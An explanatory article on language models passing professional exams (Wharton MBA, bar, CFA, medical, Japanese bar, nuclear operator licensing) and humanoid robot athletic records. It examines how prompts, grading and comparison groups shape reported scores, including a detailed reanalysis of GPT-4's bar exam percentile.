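# AI milestones in professional exams and robot acrobatics, and what they show about progress

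## The exam passes, the robot feats and three questions about them

Language models are programs that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and do tasks. Since early 2023 they have passed examinations in business, law, finance and medicine. Over a somewhat longer period humanoid robots, machines with two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions, have begun to flip, vault and outrun people. Companies and the press present many of these results as milestones, meaning publicly noted firsts. In outline, the exam results run like this:

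- January 2023: Terwiesch (2023), in *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?*, gives ChatGPT, the chatbot of the company OpenAI, a B to B- on his operations exam at the Wharton business school.
- March 2023: OpenAI puts its model GPT-4 around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, according to EDRM's *Bar Battle of the Bots* (2025).
- Spring 2025: OpenAI's o3 earns three A+s on law finals at the University of Maryland, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025).
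- December 2025: six models pass mock papers for all three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, with a best score of 97.6% on Level I, as Patel, Chen and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025).
- October 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gets 171 of 172 rheumatology questions from Spain's specialist-training exam right, as Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues found in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026).

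The robot series starts earlier and has a long gap in the middle:

- 2017: Atlas, built by the American company Boston Dynamics, becomes the first humanoid robot to do a backflip, according to heise's *EngineAI PM01*.
- 2025: 21 humanoid robots enter a half marathon in Beijing and six finish, as Mukherjee recounts in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (2026).
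- 2026: a year after that race, again according to Mukherjee, a robot beats the human world record.
- August 2026: the Chinese company Unitree claims a top speed of 12.66 metres per second for a new humanoid, according to NDTV's *Chinese Company Unveils 'Superman' Robot That Can Jump 2 Metres*.
- 22 August 2026: a humanoid runs 100 metres in 9.39 seconds in Beijing, against Usain Bolt's 9.58, according to People's Daily's *Beyond new records, China's humanoid robots better integrate into life* (2026).
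- By 25 August 2026: the robot record stands at 8.86 seconds, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026).

The evidence for some of these entries is stronger than for others. The CFA exams were practice exams. Unitree's speed comes from the company's own demonstration and has not been independently verified, whereas the two sprint times come from a public competition.

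### How a language model learns, and how it sits a test

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers cut books, web pages and program code into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a stretch of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A training program then looks up the token that followed and computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, then moves on to the next stretch of text. The rules of contract law shape the parameters without anyone typing them in, because they help predict the many texts in which lawyers apply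 them.

At this stage the model continues text but does not necessarily answer questions, so developers train it further, first on sample answers and then by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model produces several answers to a task, a scoring program gives each a number called the reward, and the training program makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Reasoning models, such as o3, learn this way to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The method works well for tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems, because a program can score the answers without human judgment.

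The model's parameters normally stay fixed during the test. The examiner sends text and the model returns text. Madrid-García and colleagues, for example, sent each rheumatology question with its answer options in their original order and one neutral instruction, "Which option is the correct answer to this question?", but no worked examples. They compared each answer with the official key and sent every request two more times to check whether the answers stayed the same.

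A model's reported exam score depends partly on how the questions are put to it and how its written answers are marked. Terwiesch marked ChatGPT's answers himself, and the Maryland law professors graded o3 on the same curve as their students. Patel and colleagues had another language model grade the written CFA answers against a marking scheme. In the same tests, GPT-4 scored 73.3% on Level I when told to answer directly and 80.9% when told to reason step by step.

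### What exams and benchmarks are for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Many benchmarks began as exams for people. The Multistate Bar Examination, which would-be lawyers take in much of the United States, has 200 multiple-choice questions on seven subjects, from evidence to torts, and counts for half the total score in states that use the Uniform Bar Examination. According to *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of language models, the benchmark version has 608 such questions, each with four options, and the score is the share of correct answers. The benchmark doesn't reproduce the conditions of exam day or cover the other half of a bar candidate's score.

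The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three models scored between 81.6% and 88.4% on 615 business-case questions when each criterion in the marking scheme earned credit separately, but much lower when an answer had to meet every criterion. A benchmark is also almost no help in judging which model is better when they all score close to the maximum. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, the company OpenEvidence reported 100% for its own model and 99.1% or more for three competitors, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*.

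Unlike a benchmark, a licensing exam helps decide who may practise a profession. A medical board or bar authority cannot watch every applicant work for years before deciding, so it tests a sample of the knowledge the work requires and turns away those who score below a pass mark. Most professions also require a degree, and many require supervised work or a character check.

Some of the exams above are not licensing exams. Terwiesch's final graded students in one course, and the Spanish exam controls entry to specialist training. Investment professionals seek the CFA charter to show employers what they can do. Half of the 11,269 candidates who sat Level III in February 2026 passed. Tricia Rothschild, the CFA Institute's interim president, described passing all three levels as a sign of persistence and of the ability to apply investment knowledge in complex, real-world situations. That is a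 reasonable conclusion about a person who has studied for years while holding down a job, but a language model can answer 88 questions without persistence, at least.

### How a robot decides what its motors do

A humanoid robot has motors at its joints and sensors that measure the angle of each joint and the tilt of the body. Its control policy is the function that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The policy runs many times a second because a robot in mid-stride is always partway through a fall. PM01, a 1.38-metre humanoid from the Chinese company EngineAI, has more than 23 independently movable axes, according to heise, and its control policy has to coordinate all of them during a flip.

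Engineers can write a control policy by hand from the equations of motion or have a computer find one by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a simulated robot tries out movements and receives a reward that might rise with forward speed and fall with every stumble. The training program adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the whole attempt, so the policy can come to include a deep crouch that has no immediate benefit but leads to a clean take-off. Developers apply the same principle to reasoning models, where the reward may depend on a correct answer.

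Viewers can't tell from a video whether a robot is reacting to its surroundings, because the routines look equally fluent either way. When two Atlas robots ran, jumped and did backflips on a parkour course, Boston Dynamics says, they matched movements from a library of templates to the platforms and gaps they perceived. In the company's earlier dance and floor routines, Atlas kept correcting its balance but did not react to its surroundings.

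### Why people take the milestones seriously

Results like these deserve attention because they are concrete. Somebody set a question and checked the answer, or timed a robot to a finish line. A claim that a model "reasons better", by contrast, could mean almost anything. The people who wrote the established exams also had no stake in how a language model would do on them.

These results also come with a human comparison. The professors in Maryland gave o3 an A+ on the same scale they apply to students every year, and a sprint time of 9.39 seconds can be compared directly with Bolt's 9.58. Outsiders understand both at once, which is hardly true of most measurements in machine learning or robotics. Exam results can therefore draw public attention that a paper on a model's average prediction penalty would not. Terwiesch published his result on 17 January 2023, and it set off a national conversation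 about AI in education, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2023), his university's student newspaper.

The exam scores reflect a real improvement between models, whatever one calls it. When Patel and colleagues gave older and newer models the same mock CFA papers, ChatGPT failed every level and GPT-4 still failed Level III, while GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and the six newest models passed all three. Robot feats are also a real test, because a machine with too little torque or a slow controller falls over. In Asianet Newsable's *China's 'Superhuman' Robot Reaches 12.66 metres Per Second, Beats Usain Bolt's Record*, the technology analyst Ma Jihua likens extreme athletic trials to the stress tests that engineers run on cars and aircraft.

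An exam pass can also matter whether or not the model understands the material. Once a chatbot can earn a B on a business school final, a professor who lets students use one unsupervised no longer knows whether a grade reflects the student's knowledge or the chatbot's. Terwiesch reached this conclusion himself and called for new exam policies.

### Three inferences from a milestone

People tend to draw up to three separate conclusions from a headline about an exam or a race: that the system has the skill the test is meant to measure, that it is capable in general, and that progress will continue at a certain pace. Each needs its own evidence, and any of them can be true while another is false. For example, a robot might have superb balance but be useless in a kitchen, and a model might be broadly capable but already close to the best its makers can achieve for some years.

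The first question is how well an exam result measures the skill it is meant to test. GPT-6 Sol scored 171 out of 172 (99.4%) in rheumatology, but when Madrid-García and colleagues also gave it written case descriptions with a list of possible diagnoses, it chose correctly in 40 of the 52 cases whose correct diagnosis was on the list (76.9%). The exam score was therefore a poor estimate of its diagnostic accuracy, although the cases were harder, many of them drawn from published reports of rare diseases, and a specialist's score might drop as well. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) also warns against reading exam scores as equivalent evidence of human competence, even though the best model in the study answered 94.8% of the questions on four Spanish health exams correctly.

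Robot films raise the same problem in a simpler form. During filming on the parkour course, Atlas successfully vaulted over a balance beam about half the time. On the other runs it cleared the beam but lost its balance and fell backward. Viewers of the finished film see a clean vault, so they can tell that Atlas is able to do one, but not how often it succeeds.

General capability is harder to infer from a tested skill. From their mock exams, Patel and colleagues concluded that reasoning models surpass the expertise required of entry-level to mid-level financial analysts. But an analyst also has to find the relevant documents, notice that a client has left something out, and answer for the recommendation afterwards, and a mock exam tests none of this. The conclusion may be right, but showing that would take evidence from analysts' work. In the Chinese city of Jinan, 110 humanoid robots danced,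 jumped and flipped in formation on 24 October 2026. Global Times' *110 humanoid robots set Guinness world record for synchronized dancing in China* also reports that some robots already sort parcels in warehouses, but that many applications remain pilots or early products because of problems with reliability, adaptability and cost, none of which synchronized dancing resolves.

Estimating the pace of progress takes at least two results measured in the same way, and forecasting takes some reason to expect that pace to last. On the Maryland professors' exams, GPT-4-turbo would have earned between B+ and D, and three semesters later o3 earned its three A+s. When the professors tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it did not noticeably outperform o3, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026), though a reader of the earlier results could easily have expected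 it to surpass the best students. The professors add that the apparent plateau may be noise in a small sample. The Beijing half marathon would have misled a forecaster in the other direction. In 2025, 15 of the 21 robots failed to finish, which suggested that the technology needed years more work, but a year later a robot ran the distance faster than any human ever had.

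## How language models came to pass professional exams

### The Wharton test, question by question

Terwiesch teaches operations management, the study of how factories, shops and other organisations get their work done, and co-wrote a widely used textbook on it. To test ChatGPT, he pasted in five of his own exam questions unchanged.

The first question described a plant that turns iron ore into briquettes in seven steps. Students had to find the bottleneck, the step with the lowest capacity. The question gave most of the capacities, but for the two reactors they had to calculate it by dividing the load by the time it spends inside. The first reactor holds 14 tons for a quarter of an hour, so its capacity is 56 tons an hour. The second holds 200 tons for four hours, so its capacity is 50. Every other step can handle at least 55 tons an hour, so the second reactor is the bottleneck. ChatGPT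 worked this out, explained it well and got an A+.

It got another A+ for a question about how much money a business has tied up in stock. The business sells antique paintings at four times what it paid for them, and expects to take in $3,000,000 a year and turn over its stock 1.5 times a year. Stock turnover is based on what the paintings cost, so the first step is to divide the revenue by 4, which gives $750,000. Dividing that by 1.5 gives the answer, $500,000. A careless student would divide the revenue itself by 1.5.

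ChatGPT did much worse on a question about a cranberry plant that receives 1,500 barrels of berries an hour, 70% wet-harvested and 30% dry-harvested. Only wet berries go through the dryer, which can handle 600 barrels an hour but receives 1,050. The separator is also too small, with a capacity of 1,200 barrels an hour for all 1,500, but the dryer is the bottleneck because its load is 175% of its capacity, compared with 125% for the separator. ChatGPT correctly named the dryer, but it only compared the machines' capacities and never split the berries into two streams. It also miscalculated the capacity of the receiving station, where five docks each take eight minutes to unload a 75-barrel truck. The correct figure is 5 × 60/8 × 75 = 2,812.5 barrels an hour. ChatGPT wrote 5 × 8 × 75 = 300, using the wrong formula and also multiplying incorrectly, since that product is 3,000. A capacity of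 300 barrels an hour would have made the station the bottleneck. Terwiesch gave the answer a C at best. After a hint to distinguish the two kinds of berries, ChatGPT replied that the bottleneck depends on the mix, although the question states the mix, and Terwiesch would go no higher than a B-.

The fourth question was about the average wait at a voting kiosk, where ten voters an hour arrive at random and each needs five minutes on average. The kiosk is therefore busy for 50 minutes in every 60, a utilisation of 5/6. Voters still have to queue, because several may arrive at once. The standard formula multiplies the average service time by the utilisation and divides by one minus the utilisation, which gives 5 × (5/6) / (1/6) = 25 minutes. ChatGPT correctly calculated the 50 busy minutes but gave that figure as the average wait, an answer Terwiesch put in the C range. When he asked again and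 mentioned queueing analysis, it went wrong in the algebra. On the third try it gave 30 minutes, which is the wait plus the five minutes of voting, and he called that a solid B.

The next day ChatGPT answered the original voting question correctly without a hint. Terwiesch wondered whether it had learned from him or he had got lucky. Luck is more likely, because a conversation doesn't change a model's parameters and the same question can produce a different answer each time.

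The last question was multiple choice and covered Kanban, a system of cards from Toyota's factories that lets a workstation produce only when someone further down the line needs more. ChatGPT endorsed three statements, including one Terwiesch had written as a trick, that Kanban always reduces inventory. This is technically false because a factory can circulate too many cards. But ChatGPT had added "if implemented correctly", and Terwiesch gave it a third A+, although a program comparing the answer with his key would have marked it wrong.

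Three A+s and two Cs average 3.2 on the usual four-point scale, slightly better than a B, but Terwiesch settled on a B to B-. He gave no weights for the questions. He noted that the performance would have barely passed the exam that lets students skip his course.

The grade therefore rests on five questions and one grader, who had written the exam and knew he was reading a chatbot's answers. Professors can grade the same work quite differently. *SoK* (2026), a study of how to grade legal answers, cites a test in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had an intraclass correlation of 0.58 with the others', where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Operations questions leave less room for dispute than legal essays, but how much credit to give a right answer reached through faulty arithmetic is still a matter of judgment, as was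 the credit for the trick question.

### What raised the scores

On the Wharton exam, ChatGPT got a multiplication wrong, used minutes per truck where it needed trucks per hour, ignored the mix of berries and did not choose a proper method for the queue problem. Developers have since improved exam scores mainly by building larger models, having them write out their reasoning, training them with reinforcement learning and giving them tools. Terwiesch tested only ChatGPT, so which method fixes which error has to be inferred from how the methods work and from results on other exams.

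Larger models, trained on more text, tend to reproduce specialised knowledge more reliably. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, tested dozens of models on questions from 14 Korean professional licensing exams. With reasoning switched off, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 53.0% correctly, and the 32-billion version 58.9%. Google's Gemma 3 scored 45.8% with 12 billion parameters and 51.0% with 27 billion. Yet the larger model in each pair passed no more exams than the smaller one. At Wharton, a larger model would probably have helped most with the voting kiosk question. ChatGPT could produce queueing formulas once Terwiesch mentioned queueing, and a larger model is more likely to connect random arrivals with those formulas unprompted.

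Written-out reasoning helps because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Answering a problem with five dependent steps at once leaves very little computation for all five. When the model writes the steps down, each result becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next. GPT-4 failed Level II of the CFA exams with 55.7% when Patel and colleagues prompted it to answer directly, and passed with 69.9% when they prompted it to think step by step. Writing out steps also helps with problems like the cranberry plant, where a student has to split the flow before comparing anything. But ChatGPT did write out its steps for that problem, and one of them was the wrong calculation, so steps are useful only if most of them are right or the model catches the wrong ones.

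Some of the remaining errors are random, like the one in ChatGPT's first attempt at the voting question, and asking several times reduces them. In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025) had models reason through each multiple-choice question five times and took the majority answer. This raised average accuracy from 61.8% with a single direct answer to 69.6%, at 11 times the cost.

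Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model itself. The voting question suits it because a program can check the answer. Suppose a model writes eight solutions and two of them reach the correct answer, 25 minutes. The program gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.25. In a common version of the method, training then makes the tokens of the two correct solutions more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the tokens of the other six less likely, in proportion to 0.25. Over many thousands of problems, this favours habits that lead to right answers, such as converting units first or checking a result against the question.

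The cranberry answer also shows a weakness of the method. ChatGPT correctly named the dryer, so a program that checked only the final answer would have given it the full reward despite the errors in its sums. The method discourages such errors only on problems where they lead to a wrong final answer.

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek give a fairly clean measure of what such training adds. V3 and R1 both have 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, largely by reinforcement learning. On the Korean exams, V3 answered 60.8% of the questions correctly and passed 4 of the 14, while R1 answered 71.3% correctly and passed 7. Hong and colleagues found that many reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts on the accountancy exam, which is full of calculations. Longer reasoning can't supply a provision of Korean law that a model never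 learned, and most reasoning models gained little on the exam for judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents.

A calculator prevents slips in multiplication but doesn't correct a wrong choice of calculation. Given ChatGPT's 5 × 8 × 75, it would have returned 3,000 barrels an hour, which is close to the correct 2,812.5 only because eight minutes per truck and 7.5 trucks per hour are similar numbers. A model that can run code could simulate thousands of voters arriving at the kiosk and find an average wait near 25 minutes without knowing the formula.

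Document search helps when a model lacks knowledge. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) cut seven volumes of American engineering handbooks into short passages. For each exam question, a program ranked the passages by the words they shared with it, giving rare words more weight, and placed the top four before the question. This raised the accuracy of a 31-billion-parameter model from 51.9% to between 62.3% and 64.6%, depending on how they cut the handbooks. A textbook page on queues would have helped ChatGPT at Wharton in much the same way as Terwiesch's hint.

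### From failing to passing the CFA exams

Finance has the best record of this progress because researchers have tested successive generations of models on the same three-level exam, the CFA. Level I consists of separate multiple-choice questions, Level II asks multiple-choice questions about longer cases, and Level III adds written answers. According to Patel and colleagues, Callanan and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT failed mock papers for the first two levels, while GPT-4 passed Level I but failed Level II. A year later, Mahfouz and colleagues reported that GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed both levels. The models still failed Level III, where GPT-4o earned only 46.2% on the written questions.

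In 2025, Shetty and colleagues tested 23 models on 60 multiple-choice questions and 43 essay questions from mock CFA Level III exams. The overall score was the average of the multiple-choice and essay scores. OpenAI's o4-mini came first with 79.1%, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 77.3%. They estimated the pass mark at 63% in some places and 65% in others. The difference matters only for models that scored between the two, such as Palmyra-fin, a model trained specially for finance, which scored 63.4%.

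The leading models had similar scores on the multiple-choice questions, most of them between 71% and 77%. Reasoning models beat the others by less than 4 points on those questions but by more than 13 on the essays, where a certified CFA grader gave them 76.0% on average and the others 62.5%. The grader and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, each marked all 989 essay answers. They gave the same score to about 70% of the answers, and the human's scores were 5.6 points higher on average. The best models passed under either grader.

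The top scores are still somewhat generous. For each model, Shetty and colleagues combined the best multiple-choice result with the best essay result, even if the model had received different instructions for each. For o4-mini's essays, they also had the model write three versions of each answer, rate them itself and submit the one it rated highest, whereas a human candidate gets one attempt.

In December 2025, Patel and colleagues tested models on all three levels with 980 mock questions (540 for Level I, 176 for Level II and 264 for Level III). Passing Level I required 70% overall and at least 60% in every topic. Level II required 60% overall and at least 50% in every topic, and Level III required an average of 63% across the multiple-choice and written halves. They retested the older models on the same exams, so the scores below are comparable. All the scores come from runs in which they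 instructed the models to reason step by step.

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 64.4% | 48.3% | 52.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4 | 80.9% | 69.9% | 65.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 73.9% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.3% | 85.8% | 81.8% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.8% | 89.8% | 74.2% | 79.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.9% | 86.4% | 78.0% | 80.2% |
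| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 92.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0% | 92.0% | 80.3% | 92.0% |

The last six are the reasoning models, and all of them passed every level. GPT-4 averaged 62.0% at Level III, one point short of passing. GPT-4o's written score was about 20 points above the previous year's 46.2%. Patel and colleagues attribute this to newer mock papers and a later version of the model, which is a reason not to compare scores across studies too closely. They describe the written scores, which o4-mini assigned, as approximations until qualified humans have checked them.

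GPT-5 made no mistakes on the 55 questions in quantitative methods at Levels I and II, the kind of work ChatGPT had done badly at Wharton. Ethics now had the highest error rates. Patel and colleagues see this as a shift, because earlier research had found calculation to be the main weakness, but the exam had also changed. Only 22.0% of their Level I questions needed a calculation, compared with 42.4% in the 2023 study. Even the old ChatGPT got only 8 of 43 quantitative questions wrong on the new papers, compared with 41 of 81 in ethics.

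In one ethics question, an analyst and his supervisor built an investment model for their own use. Their employer looked at it but did not need it, and they then sold it to a pension manager and disclosed the sale. GPT-5 answered that both had broken the professional standards by accepting the money before they had their employer's written consent. According to the answer key, neither had, because they had kept their employer informed and offered it the model first. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 nearly failed because of ethics. Each got 11 of the 24 Level II ethics questions wrong, and two more errors would have put them below the 50% floor.

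### Results in other professions

Language models passed medical exams early. GPT-4 passed all three steps of the American medical licensing exam without any special medical training, according to Hwang and colleagues, and GPT-6 Sol's score on a rheumatology exam was almost perfect. On Korean licensing exams in 2025, several of the leading models passed most of those in medicine but failed most of those in law and accountancy. Medical knowledge is largely the same everywhere, so a model can learn it from text in any language. OpenAI's o3-mini and two other models scored over 85% on the Korean pharmacists' exam but failed it because they fell below the minimum in its legal section.

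Accountancy has been harder. None of the leading models that Hong and colleagues tested passed the Korean public accountant exam. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, passed 12 of the 14 exams, failing those for accountants and judicial scriveners. In a newer study, *RealFin* (2026), five general-purpose models correctly answered between 69% and 81% of a set of Chinese accountancy questions. They were weakest at complex calculation, though the five included older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models built for finance did worse than the general-purpose ones, as Palmyra-fin had on the CFA essays.

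The latest law school grades are the Maryland ones for GPT-5.5. Models have now passed software testing exams too. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) tested 60 models on 1,171 questions from 30 certification exams, and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 65% on every exam. Small changes to the questions lowered scores, even for strong models, which suggests that a pass isn't proof of a reliable skill.

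### Exams that models failed

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and its entrance exam is for lawyers with at least five years of experience. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the 2025 exam: GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Bielik, a smaller Polish model. They also built a system that retrieved statutes and past rulings for the models to use. All three models scored satisfactorily on the knowledge test, which has 50 questions with three options each. None passed the second part, which gives candidates two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. The models cited the wrong provisions, invented material and argued poorly.

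The result was surprising because the researchers' trial runs on five past exams had looked promising. They had also tried using language models as graders, but the models' grades often differed from the official committee's. Results had been similarly mixed in Brazil, where Karp and colleagues report that models passed the bar exam's 80-question multiple-choice stage but wrote incomplete or incoherent petitions in the second stage.

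Language models had trouble with even the multiple-choice part of Japan's bar exam. Many of its questions present several statements and ask for the right combination of true and false. A candidate who judges each statement correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, has a 61% chance (0.85³) of getting three statements right and a 44% chance of getting five right. The exam gives some partial credit, but a second mistake in a group of questions removes it. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (Shin, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 averaged 67 out of 175 points on the 2024 exam paper, below the pass mark of 93. In constitutional law, the model scored 8 points, and candidates need at least 20.

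Shin then trained GPT-4.1 on earlier exams in two ways. Training on 2,770 separate true-or-false statements did not improve its average score, which was 64.0. Training on a much smaller set of whole questions, in the exam's own format, raised the average to 92.3. Having the model then check its own answers raised the score to 94.7, a narrow pass. The model evidently had to practise combining judgments as well as making them. But Shin also told it to give only the final digits, without explanation, so it could not write out its reasoning steps, which had enabled GPT-4 to pass CFA Level II.

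The American nuclear regulator requires would-be reactor operators to score 80% on the written exam, with no rounding up. Hwang and colleagues gave 14 past papers from the exam's general section to Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download. It answered 51.9% of the questions correctly and passed none of the papers. Giving it handbook passages raised its score, but it still passed none. They then trained the model on 3,577 other questions from the regulator's question bank, each with a worked solution written by a stronger model. The trained model passed 4 papers without the handbook passages. With them, it passed 8 and answered 79.8% of all questions correctly. Some of the exam questions were modified versions of ones in the bank, so the training may have inflated the scores a little. Hwang and colleagues point out that nobody would call a person who passed 8 of 14 sittings reliably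 qualified.

These exams all cover specialised material that is scarce in general training text. Polish procurement law and the rules of Japanese courts fill far fewer web pages than American law or medicine, and much of the writing on reactor operation is in company manuals. The remedies that worked, past papers and handbooks, both gave the model that material. But scarcity doesn't explain everything. The models that took the Polish exam could search the statutes and still wrote poor judgments, and in Japan extra practice on single statements of law didn't help.

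The choice of model probably also mattered. GPT-4.1, which was used in both the Polish and the Japanese tests, is not a reasoning model. On the CFA essays, the human grader gave it 68.5% and o4-mini 79.9%. The strongest reasoning models of 2026 might well pass where GPT-4.1 failed, but a pass would matter less for nuclear plants, because many operators are not allowed to send plant documents to an outside company. Hwang and colleagues chose Gemma 4 because it runs on a single workstation with no network connection.

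## How a score becomes a pass or a percentile

Before anyone can report that a language model passed an exam, someone has to choose the questions, write the prompts, decide which runs to count, mark the answers and find the pass mark. A percentile also requires a group of people to compare the model with. Any of these choices can change the result. The best-documented example is GPT-4's disputed score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which OpenAI put around the top 10% of test takers.

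The exam takes 12 hours over two days and is worth 400 points. Half the points are for multiple-choice questions, 120 are for six essays, and 80 are for two performance tests, in which candidates write a document such as a legal memo using facts and law supplied with the question. Each state sets its own pass mark between 260 and 273, most commonly 270.

### Choosing the questions and putting them to the model

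For *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave the exam to a pre-release version of GPT-4. They took the essays and performance tests from the July 2022 exam. The multiple-choice questions came from a practice exam that the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the bar exam, had put together from past questions. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reports that GPT-4 took all sections of the July 2022 exam, but no human candidate ever sat this combination. Mixing the two sources matters little if the practice exam is as hard as a live one.

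Researchers sometimes have to leave questions out. In *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, which covers three German medical licensing exams, GPT-4 answered 85% of 937 questions correctly, above the pass mark of 60%. The model could not process images at the time, so the researchers dropped the questions that depended on them from their later analyses. To see whether this had made the exam easier, they checked how students had done on the remaining questions and found it about as hard as before.

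Katz and his co-authors told GPT-4 to answer as if it were taking the bar exam. They gave it each essay question one part at a time, lightly reworded, because it wrote more detailed answers that way. Human candidates get the whole question at once and have about half an hour to answer it.

Changing only the prompt can change a score substantially. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tested GPT-4 on the same multiple-choice questions with two prompts. It got 70.9% right with a bare instruction to answer and 79.5% with a detailed prompt that included worked examples. That difference of about 17 questions out of 200 raises GPT-4 from the 70th to the 95th percentile of July candidates on the multiple-choice half of the exam, because so many people score between those two scores.

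Because a model's answers vary from run to run, Katz and colleagues ran each of several settings three times and reported the average, 75.7%. Martínez repeated the test with 50 runs and got 75.6%, so this part of the result is reliable. In an earlier paper, some of the same researchers instead headlined GPT-3.5's score with the best combination of prompt and settings, which was 50.3%, while the averages were between 42% and 46%.

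Time limits raise a similar problem. When Karp and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the knowledge test of the Polish procurement exam, a rate limit on their queries left 20 of the 50 questions unanswered after an hour. The model got 20 of the other 30 right, so its score could accurately be reported as 40% of the test or 67% of the questions it reached.

### From answers to points

Bar examiners convert a candidate's count of correct answers to a scale meant to keep scores comparable between easier and harder versions of the exam. GPT-4's 75.7% is about 151 correct answers out of 200. Martínez multiplied that count by 190/200, which gives about 144, and used a conversion chart to convert the result to 158 points.

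GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6, or 70%, on the essays and the performance tests. Katz and colleagues credited it with the same percentage of the available points, 84 of 120 for the essays and 56 of 80 for the performance tests. They put its multiple-choice score at 157, for a total of 297. OpenAI's figure is 298.

Real examiners scale essay marks to have about the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores, rather than converting them in simple proportion. The value of a 4.2 therefore depends on how well everyone else wrote, and the 140 points for GPT-4's written work are an approximation even if every mark was right.

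The marks are also open to doubt. Two of the researchers, a tenured law professor and a licensed attorney, debated each mark and say they tried to be somewhat conservative. Colleagues who read samples gave equal or higher marks. But Martínez points out that official graders work from a detailed guide to each question, train in its use, and calibrate their marks by first grading 30 practice essays blind. The two researchers reported no such guide or training. They compared GPT-4's work with "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose bar examiners do not say what marks those answers earned. They also knew, at least at first, that they were reading a model's essays.

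GPT-4 still passes despite all this. It scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, and Martínez agrees that the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong for it to have failed. Its percentile is more sensitive to marking errors. He calculates that if its score on the written half of the exam were 9 points too high, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time candidates on that half.

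### Where the 90th percentile came from

A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored below a given result, so the same score can have different percentiles in different groups. Suppose a model scores 75 on an exam where human scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 10. If the group's average is 62, the model is 1.3 standard deviations above it, at the 90th percentile. If the average is 70, the model is half a standard deviation above it, at the 69th percentile.

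The bar examiners publish no percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report gave no source for the one it reported. That figure probably came from a footnote in the March 2023 draft by Katz and his co-authors, which put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) identifies that exam as the one Illinois held in February 2019. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the February chart but at the 70th on the Illinois chart for July. Martínez places GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile on the July chart.

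February candidates score lower because most of them have already failed once. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 people were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The state's pass rates at the time of the dispute were 43% for February and 68% for July, according to Reuters.

July candidates include repeaters too, about 23% nationally, so Martínez also estimated where GPT-4 would stand among first-time candidates. Their published average on the multiple-choice half is 143.8, which he doubled to 287.6 because examiners scale the written half to match. To estimate the spread, he assumed a bell curve and worked backwards from New York's pass mark and pass rate. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the average, which puts it at the 62nd percentile.

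To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, he removed every score below 270. That takes out 31% of first-time candidates and leaves 69%. About 62% of the whole group scored below GPT-4, and 62 minus 31 is 31, so GPT-4 beat 31 out of every 69 who passed, or 45%. (His abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is the figure in his own chart for a score of 300.)

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tests |
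|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

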